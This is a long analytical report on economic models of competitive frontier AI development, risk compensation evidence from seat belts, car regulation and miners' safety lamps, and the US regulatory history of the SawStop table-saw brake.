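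Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem for frontier AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research on more capable AI, research on safety, and serving customers. Safety knowledge grows each month and makes every later AI model less dangerous, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

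In this model, labs go too fast for two reasons. They compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab would also destroy what all of them have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss.

Suppose three labs are level, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds 2.5 percent to the value of its stake. Getting the money sooner adds another 0.25 percent. The lab's total gain is therefore 2.75 percent. It bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, so it will accept a month's delay only if that removes three times as much hazard, or about 8.3 percentage points. For *N* labs, the general formula is

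hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, no lab's chance of winning would change, and the whole hazard would count in the decision. The hurdle would then be just *r*, or 0.25 points, compared with 33 times that for the racing lab.

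The table shows what follows in the main scenario, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety throughout:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
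| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. Because of this growth, labs with only 0.06 percent of their computing power in research can still finish.

Competition and shared hazard together make catastrophe much more likely than either does alone. With both, the chance is 75 percent. It would be 12 percent if the labs shared the hazard but speed did not help them win, and 33 percent if they competed for the prize but each took into account all the hazard from its own research. More labs also mean more danger, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed.

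These figures are the consequences of a scenario, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and then chose the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that number. We can therefore use the model to calculate how strong the prize must be if labs are racing, and how much a common rule would then change, but not to test whether they are racing.

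The size of that change depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge keeps accumulating at a steady rate. If it didn't, going slowly would only lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous systems, so the labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

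### What one lab or an audit can change

A single lab that slowed down would help only a little. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because each would have a better chance of winning and so gain less from extra speed. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The careful lab would also give up nearly all its chance of winning. If all three promised to go slowly, each would still gain by breaking the promise, so in the model a purely voluntary pledge on speed would fail.

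Audits have a different weakness, which is that labs would still want to finish first. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it set no limit on speed. If the audits got every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would take computing power away from customers to raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

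Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. That is right within the model, but more safety work could still reduce the danger. It would lower the danger by 21 points, slightly more than the 18 points from one lab almost stopping its research, and would require each lab to give up much less. The model does not cover how well auditors do their job, so it cannot show whether real audits would increase safety work enough to come close to that reduction.

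The only other way to slow the labs in the model is for all of them to publish their capability research immediately. Each lab's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign competitors could read what they published.

A common rule loses most of its benefit if an important competitor stays outside it. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a foreign rival that the rule does not bind. At the 0.06 percent pace, that rival would overtake the domestic labs after about 13.6 months. Even the slowest common pace that keeps the domestic labs ahead until they finish would leave a 72 percent chance of a global catastrophe.

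### A race between real people

All of this assumes that competitors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies in a simple race for money. Of those recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

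In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also paid a small amount straight away:

| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

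The rules made a single Unsafe choice very attractive. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the 60 percent group, that player's risk of a setback would be under 7 percent and their expected earnings about 103 units.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, but they weren't. The researchers had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

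When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was about a fifth and not significant (p = 0.113). People who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

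Everybody in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt other people. Still, if developers copy each other's carelessness as the players did, a rule that stops one developer from being careless could also keep others from becoming careless.

### Do the models describe real companies?

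Drug companies gain a lot from being first to sell a treatment, yet they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute this to regulators refusing to approve untested drugs, injured patients being able to sue, and doctors and patients preferring medicines known to be safe. These constraints undermine the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' race model that a team can choose any safety level and finish sooner by choosing a low one. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 in that model, the chance of disaster with two teams would fall from 50 to 10 percent, and neither team would lose its chance of winning.

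The example shows that strong competition and safety can coexist, but it hardly shows that competitors will be careful if left alone. Grey and Segerie found in 2025 that AI had few approval requirements and undeveloped liability rules, and that customers struggled to judge how safe a product was. Drug approval also keeps a company from reaching the market until the safety work is finished, which the audits in Gan's model do not do.

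Customers may themselves push companies towards safety. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, however fast it was. If that is true of AI in general, safety does not reduce a company's score, and the basic trade-off in the models disappears. Tsoy's travel agencies, which gained customers by having a more reliable chatbot, were in this position. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, accept that buyers can reward safety if they can tell which products are safe, but doubt that buyers of complex AI systems can. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. The objection is therefore strong for everyday errors but weak for the rare catastrophe that the race models describe.

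Arriving first may also be worth less than the models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some scholars think latecomers often do better. AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. Gan's results depend heavily on how much early arrival matters to winning the prize, which nobody has measured. If it mattered half as much as Gan assumes, the labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, the figures would be 95 and 81 percent.

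A further objection is that racing is bad even for the racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address this mainly to governments. Supporters of racing think that the first country with AGI could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that reflect this view and then revise them twice. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| What happens | Supporters' view | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is also less decisive |
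|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race, rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| You hold back, rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first revision accounts for the dangers of a hurried race, including war, misuse and loss of control over the AI. These dangers make the outcome worse if both countries race, but each would still gain by racing whatever its rival did. The second revision accounts for doubts about how much the winner would gain, since a country only slightly behind might not be helpless and could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If both countries were holding back, neither would then gain by starting a race.

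But the revised numbers give only weak support for restraint. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government unsure about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to, that a country makes a race more likely by starting one, and that it can use agreements or threats to discourage others. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a mutual race should be scored below 0, and holding back would be better even against a country that raced.

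*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two countries. Self-interest can lead them to a moratorium if they fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing, but if they fear losing more, both race. The corresponding factor in Armstrong and colleagues' model is enmity, or how bad each team thinks it would be for the other to win. With two teams and μ equal to 1, an enmity of 1 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster and an enmity of 0.5 gives none. People can accept both models and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how bad losing would be.

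A race can happen even if it harms everyone in it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams end up worse off than if they had all been careful. To avoid this, they need some way to act on their shared interest.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that watching each other may be enough to keep competing firms from racing. In their model, two firms can race, pause or go at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose that profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half of racing speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 2 percent a year. Both are then better off keeping pace if racing brings an effective disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year.

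Each firm might still want to get ahead of the other, so whether pacing lasts depends on how large the danger is. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, as with the two airlines that would each screen luggage only if the other did. When the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable, because even a firm that cares only about its profits does better by pausing, whether or not its rival has paused. This result challenges the assumption, in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's, that competitors choose once and never respond to each other.

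The result is encouraging, but it requires both firms to recognise the danger and to see what the other is doing. AI companies often have unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is easier if competitors trust each other and would lose little if one of them broke the agreement. A company that thinks a rival's secret lead would be permanent would expect to lose a great deal.

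### Subsidies that help and subsidies that backfire

Governments could also try to make safety cheaper, for example by subsidising the computing power that AI companies use. Jensen and colleagues examine this with a model in which each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a firm more likely to win, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. The odds that a firm avoids a disaster are

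s = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α / p^θ

Here *p* is the system's performance, which grows with the computing power used, raised to the power β. The exponent α sets how quickly safety improves with spending, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well. *A* measures how easy safety is in general.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy leads every firm to double its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent. If θ is 2, they fall by 29 percent, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for how much harder the systems have become to control. For identical firms, cheaper computing power therefore reduces the danger only when θ is less than α/β. When θ is higher, raising the price of computing power would reduce the danger.

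The effect of subsidising just one firm depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because no competitor can catch up and the favoured firm can spend freely on precautions. A small one can make the race less safe, because it is still close and the firm spends the extra money on winning. The safe outcome also depends on the assumption that the prize has a fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, the favoured firm might keep pushing ahead even without a close competitor.

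Subsidising the most careful firm reliably improves safety only in special cases. Jensen and colleagues call a firm safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising such a firm is better than subsidising a rival that thinks safety is almost effortless. When the two firms' views are closer together, the same subsidy may do more harm than good, because the unsubsidised firm cuts corners to keep up and the careful firm's extra precautions may not make up for it. If the careful firm is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise the less careful one. That firm can then slow down, and the careful firm will not take many more risks to catch it. The researchers solved the model for many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions they did not test.

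## When a safeguard leads people to take more risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and an AI developer with a better way of controlling its models may release a more powerful one. Similarly, a firm that gets cheaper computing power may use it to try to win a race instead of using it for precautions.

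Suppose 100 people a year die on a road, and a safeguard would cut that to 60 if nobody drove differently. If drivers speed up a little and 75 people die, the faster driving has offset part of the benefit. If 100 die, it has offset all of the benefit, and if 110 die, the safeguard has increased deaths overall.

### A developer who trades safety for performance

A small example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how a full offset can come about. A developer chooses the performance *q* of its AI system. The system causes an accident with probability *q*/*a*, where *a* is the amount of safety knowledge. The developer earns *q* if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, so it maximises

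q × (1 − q/a)

Raising *q* increases what the developer earns if all goes well, but also the chance that it earns nothing. The two effects balance when 1 − 2*q*/*a* = 0, which gives *q* = *a*/2. The accident probability is then 50 percent, whatever *a* is. Doubling safety knowledge makes any given system half as dangerous, but the developer responds by doubling performance, which doubles its expected earnings and leaves bystanders no safer.

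This changes if performance has a limit, say 1. The developer chooses 0.5 when *a* is 1, and 1 when *a* is 2, so the accident probability is 50 percent in both cases. When *a* is 4, the developer would choose 2 but is limited to 1, so the probability falls to 25 percent.

The result also depends on what the developer has to lose. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows with a similar model that more safety work can raise the risk when a developer would be better off without AI than after a catastrophe. In the example, suppose an accident also costs the developer 1, because it destroys an existing business or because the developer has to pay damages. The best choice becomes (*a* − 1)/2, up to the limit of 1:

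| Safety knowledge (*a*) | Accident probability, nothing else to lose | Accident probability, accident costs an extra 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

The developer with more to lose never takes more risk than the other developer. But with little safety knowledge it releases nothing, so its risk rises at first as safety knowledge grows. The essay compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer would crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight.

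A net rise in accidents therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard was a mistake. If the extra cost of 1 is compensation that fully covers the harm to bystanders, and the developer's earnings reflect what the system is worth to society, the choices in the right-hand column are best for everybody. The left-hand column is more worrying because the developer there ignores the harm to others.

### A breakthrough that every competitor can use

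Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe analysed the same choice for competing AI companies in the safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring the model, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, or make them act according to human values, and tell every company about it. Several years later in this scenario, the systems in use are as risky as before.

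In the model, the breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also makes aiming for higher performance less dangerous. Each company then aims higher to beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. The offset also occurs with a single developer, as described above, but competition usually makes it larger.

A breakthrough does lower the risk once companies reach a point where better performance is prohibitively expensive, because they can no longer trade the extra safety for performance. Small improvements may therefore not lower the risk until the cost of safety has fallen far enough for companies to reach that limit. Safety research may help most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already at the limit, while cautious ones have more room to increase performance. Research could also raise the limit, in which case Modeling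 Cooperation expects companies to offset some of the safety gain again.

Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because the rise requires both an improvement that works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins the race. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the possibility more weight because, in its model, risk can rise with a single developer and no race. But it also expects extra risk-taking to offset only part of the benefit in most cases. The offset was also partial in Gan's model of racing labs.

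In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that risk can also rise on net when two states race for a military technology. In each period of their model, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker, safer one. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Knowledge grows over time, and a state that reaches the third and highest level can deploy the technology with no risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which measures the enmity between the two states and is less than 1.

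In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the second state catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy the powerful version immediately. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

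| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 22% | 4% |
| 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

Safety research that lowered the risk per deployment from 22 to 16 percent would make a disaster about four times as likely. Even lowering the risk to 5 percent would leave the states slightly worse off than when the technology was too dangerous to use. These figures are for the case where the states settle on the safest stable outcome.

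When states are more hostile, a smaller safety improvement is enough to help, because they are more willing to deploy the powerful version anyway. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can lower the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. Waiting could backfire if the researchers overestimate how cautious the states are, because withholding a safeguard from a state that will deploy the weapon regardless makes the deployment more dangerous.

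The model also suggests that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. The state that is behind may gamble on deploying early if it hates to lose and its inferior technology might still win. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this idea only weak support.

### Car safety rules and seat belt laws

Models can show that a large offset is possible, but measuring its size requires data. Most of the evidence comes from cars. Researchers often look at pedestrian deaths. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die.

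The economist Sam Peltzman started the debate with *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). He studied how American road deaths, along with economic and other variables, changed after the federal government set standards for new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the features the rules covered: seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths. They had saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents.

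Careless driving was only part of his explanation. He also argued that the engineering studies ignored the safety people would have bought without rules. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published that December, he described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates lumped different road users together and that he used poor substitutes for things he could not measure directly. When Robertson distinguished deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles and removed the misleading measures, the same model showed that regulation had saved lives. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

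Robertson's later study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), used more detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. It compared regulated with unregulated vehicles, allowing for type and age. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. This comparison is stronger evidence than a national trend, because many other things changed on American roads in the same years as the rules.

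Seat belt laws make a better test, since states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 to estimate how much each kind of law increased belt use, and then how that increase affected deaths. A law that let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while a weaker law raised it by about 11.

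This two-step method deals with a problem that had misled earlier researchers. People are more likely to buckle up where or when driving is dangerous, so high belt use can go along with many deaths even if belts save lives. In a simple comparison, Cohen and Einav found that belts appeared to increase deaths among the people in cars. When they allowed for lasting differences between states, belts appeared to reduce them. The estimated benefit nearly doubled when they used only the changes in belt use that the laws explained. They argued that the timing of the laws depended mostly on legislative politics rather than the number of road deaths.

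Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A smaller data set on the number of accidents was consistent with these results.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving that endangered only the people in the car could explain part of the shortfall. So could the order in which people start wearing belts, since the people most likely to crash tend to be the last to do so. The second explanation is more plausible because pedestrian deaths did not rise.

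Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9 percent, and most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on other road users. But when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state tightened a weak law. Two versions that used the logarithm of the death rate also showed more such deaths, one after strict laws and the other after weak ones, though the result for strict laws disappeared when the data up to 2019 were included. A full offset is therefore very unlikely for seat belts, but a small one remains possible.

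### The miners' safety lamp

The safety lamp is an older case and harder to judge. Early nineteenth-century coal miners worked by open flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy found that a cylinder of wire gauze around a flame absorbed enough heat to keep it from igniting the gas outside. The historian Frank James writes that the local rector, John Hodgson, and others successfully tested the lamps in nearby Hebburn colliery in January 1816. In *Safety Underground* (2015), he notes that the lamps saved lives but also let mine owners work deeper seams with more firedamp.

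The mining engineer John Buddle thought the safety lamp had reduced the kinds of explosion he described in his 1829 *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* of the House of Lords. But the loss of life had stayed about the same over the previous 34 years, and the lamp had been in use for a little under half of them. He attributed this to mines that could not have been worked without the lamp. An instruction book for miners, reprinted by the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines in 1842, likewise described gas as an almost insurmountable obstacle to working many collieries before the lamp.

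These sources are good evidence that the lamp opened up dangerous seams, but much weaker evidence that this cancelled its benefit. Buddle gave one rough comparison from memory, and James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. They could both be right, because if output doubled and the number of deaths stayed the same, deaths per ton would halve.

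Deeper mining also had other causes. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that steam engines for pumping and hoisting were already taking English miners into deeper and gassier seams before Davy began his work. The lamp also had defects. Hansard records a speaker in the Commons in 1886 quoting an official warning that an unshielded Davy lamp was almost certain to cause an accident in explosive gas moving faster than six feet a second, a brisk walking pace. Some later deaths may therefore have happened because the lamp failed, rather than because people relied on it too much. The Engineer's *Lighting the way for mine safety* cites an 1866 complaint that the lamp's poor light indirectly caused many deaths.

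Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, a nineteenth-century report, blamed the miners. It said that explosions had greatly increased since the safety lamp was introduced and that some men treated the lamp as a charm against the gas. But the owners, who did not dig the coal themselves, usually decided whether to open a gassy seam. They got more coal to sell, while the miners faced much of the added danger.

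Mines became safer in the long run even as they grew deeper. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, credit improved lamps and ventilation with much of the decline in deaths. In France, the deepest mine went from 630 metres in 1873 to over 800 in 1895. The number of miners rose by two-thirds between 1885 and the turn of the century, but the number of deaths each year stayed about the same, so the risk to each miner fell by around 40 percent. Deaths from firedamp explosions fell by three-quarters.

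### Where large offsets are likely

Offsets should be largest where people gain a lot from a little more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* contrasts airline passengers with drivers in NASCAR, an American car racing series. Passengers would gain little from a pilot flying recklessly, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win. The essay cites studies that found especially strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR. Ordinary driving falls in between, since speeding saves a commuter only a few minutes.

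People must also notice the protection before they take more risk because of it. A driver who doesn't know that the steering column absorbs energy has no reason to drive faster because of it. Someone who overrates a safeguard may take on more extra risk than it removes. The response takes time, so a study done soon after a safeguard is introduced may miss much of it, although people get the full benefit in the meantime.

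Modeling Cooperation adds that the offset tends to be larger where others bear the harm and no regulation limits the risk. Frontier AI could meet all these conditions, but only if developers are holding back for safety. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that they were. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they can't respond to a new safeguard by speeding up, so safety work simply makes their systems safer. The reader added that much safety research would be useful even if developers did hold back, because it helps them agree on how great the danger is, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead. The essay's author mostly agreed that developers were not holding back much yet, but thought they might well do so as systems became more dangerous.

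### Limiting the risk instead of requiring a device

A rule that requires a safeguard leaves people free to take more risk elsewhere. A rule can instead limit the activity, as a speed limit does, or limit the risk itself. The table applies each kind of rule to the developer from the worked example who has nothing else to lose, this time with no technical limit on performance. Suppose the required device raises safety knowledge from 1 to 2, and later improvements raise it to 4:

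| Rule | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device required, performance free | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Performance at most 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Accident probability at most 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under a limit on risk, the developer can turn each gain in safety knowledge into performance while bystanders stay protected, whereas under a limit on performance each gain lowers the risk. A limit on risk also gives the developer a good reason to pay for safety research, because doubling safety knowledge doubles the performance it may offer. In coal mines, a limit on gas in the air where men worked would have protected them more than a requirement to carry lamps, because an owner could not have met the limit by handing out lamps and opening a gassier seam.

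A limit on risk requires somebody to measure the risk. An inspector can see whether a car has seat belts, and inspectors eventually became able to test the air in a mine, but nobody can yet measure the chance that an advanced AI system will cause a catastrophe. A limit on performance requires measuring only performance, but it also forbids powerful systems that happen to be safe.

A limit on each developer's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 percent. Keeping the total at 10 percent would mean limiting each developer to about 1 percent, and lowering that limit whenever another developer joined.

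## Making and enforcing a rule that requires a safeguard

Even a rule that requires a single, well-tested device can fail, because the government may never adopt it or firms may not obey it. American regulators spent 22 years considering whether to require automatic brakes on table saws, then dropped the idea. Laws on steamboat boilers and car exhaust did take effect, but their results depended heavily on who inspected the equipment and what they tested.

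### How the saw brake works

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether he could stop the blade fast enough to prevent a serious injury. Adler (2017) recounts in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass tested his prototype on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a sticking plaster.

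The blade carries a small electrical signal. The human body conducts electricity better than dry wood, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. That change releases an aluminium brake, which springs into the blade and stops it, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. SawStop, the company Gass founded, says on its page *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) SAFETY TECHNOLOGY is what makes a* that this takes less than five milliseconds. The owner then has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade. Wet wood and metal also conduct electricity and can set off the brake by mistake, so users can switch the brake off temporarily.

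The proposed rule would have required a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. It did not mention electricity or brakes. The limit was based on research showing that cuts deeper than about 4 millimetres are much harder to treat, with half a millimetre subtracted for the outer skin. At one metre per second, a hand moves one millimetre every millisecond, so the saw has only a few milliseconds to react. In government tests, a SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe. The cut would be deeper if the hand moved faster, as it can when the blade catches the wood and pulls the hand in.

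### From petition to withdrawal

Gass tried for several years to license his invention to saw manufacturers, without success. In April 2003 he and his partners petitioned the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on all table saws. They began selling their own saws the next year.

The commission voted to grant the petition on July 11, 2006, but four days later it no longer had enough members to act. It published a first notice requesting comments in October 2011. The staff then struggled to find out which types of saw were injuring people. *Table Saw Update 2019* (Pollitzer and Kim, 2019) reports that one survey failed because the interviewers had influenced the answers, and another because 62 percent of the completed investigations could not identify the type of saw. The commission proposed a rule in May 2017, after a 3–2 vote, and a revised version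 in November 2023, after a 3–1 vote. In August 2025, under new leadership, it announced that it was abandoning the rule. The formal notice (CPSC, 2025) followed on September 29.

The industry could have adopted the requirement itself. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an organisation that writes safety standards, twice asked its table saw committee to add such a requirement. The committee rejected it by 14 votes to 7 in 2015 and by 12 to 5 in 2016. Manufacturers objected partly because they thought the test was not ready.

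### Whether better guards had already solved the problem

The CPSC cannot impose a rule if the industry follows a voluntary standard that adequately reduces the risk. From January 2010, UL's voluntary standard required new saws to have a modular guard. This is a plastic cover that users can remove for certain cuts while leaving in place a metal plate that helps keep the wood from jumping back. A central question was therefore whether this guard worked.

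CPSC's revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), found no sign that the new guard had reduced injuries. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 people for blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, and the number of injuries per saw showed no significant trend. But the agency's study of injuries in 2017 found that saws with the older guard were about seven times as likely to injure someone as saws with the new one.

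These findings are hard to reconcile. If half of all saws had the new guard by 2017, and it cut the risk to a seventh, injuries per saw should have fallen by about 43 percent. Instead, the rate was 34.7 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010 and 38.1 in 2017. The buyers of new saws may have been more careful or used their saws less, but the 2017 study did not measure either. Pollitzer and Kim recommended a follow-up study because the agency's estimate of the rule's benefits depended on the answer.

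The flat trend is more persuasive because there is a good reason the guard might do little. The toolmakers' trade association reported that in accidents on saws with the new guard, more than half of the users had removed it. In terms of this report's opening formula, coverage had risen but correct use was still low. The brake, by contrast, works without any action by the user and switches itself back on whenever the saw restarts.

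### The estimated costs and benefits

The CPSC estimated that doctors and hospitals treat 49,176 blade injuries a year. Amputations made up about 9 percent of these injuries but more than half of the total cost of $3.97 billion. The agency expected the rule to cost $208 million to $401 million a year, including the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw, and to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

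The agency assumed in its text that the brake would prevent 90 percent of the harm, but its final figures use 100 percent. The table corrects this and tries some less favourable assumptions, using the agency's figures for everything else:

| Assumption | Net benefit if costs are low | Net benefit if costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| Brake prevents all the harm (as published) | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |
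| Brake prevents 90% | $2.07 billion | $1.11 billion |
| Brake prevents 70% | $1.56 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Brake prevents 90%, pain and suffering count for nothing | $0.50 billion | $0.07 billion |

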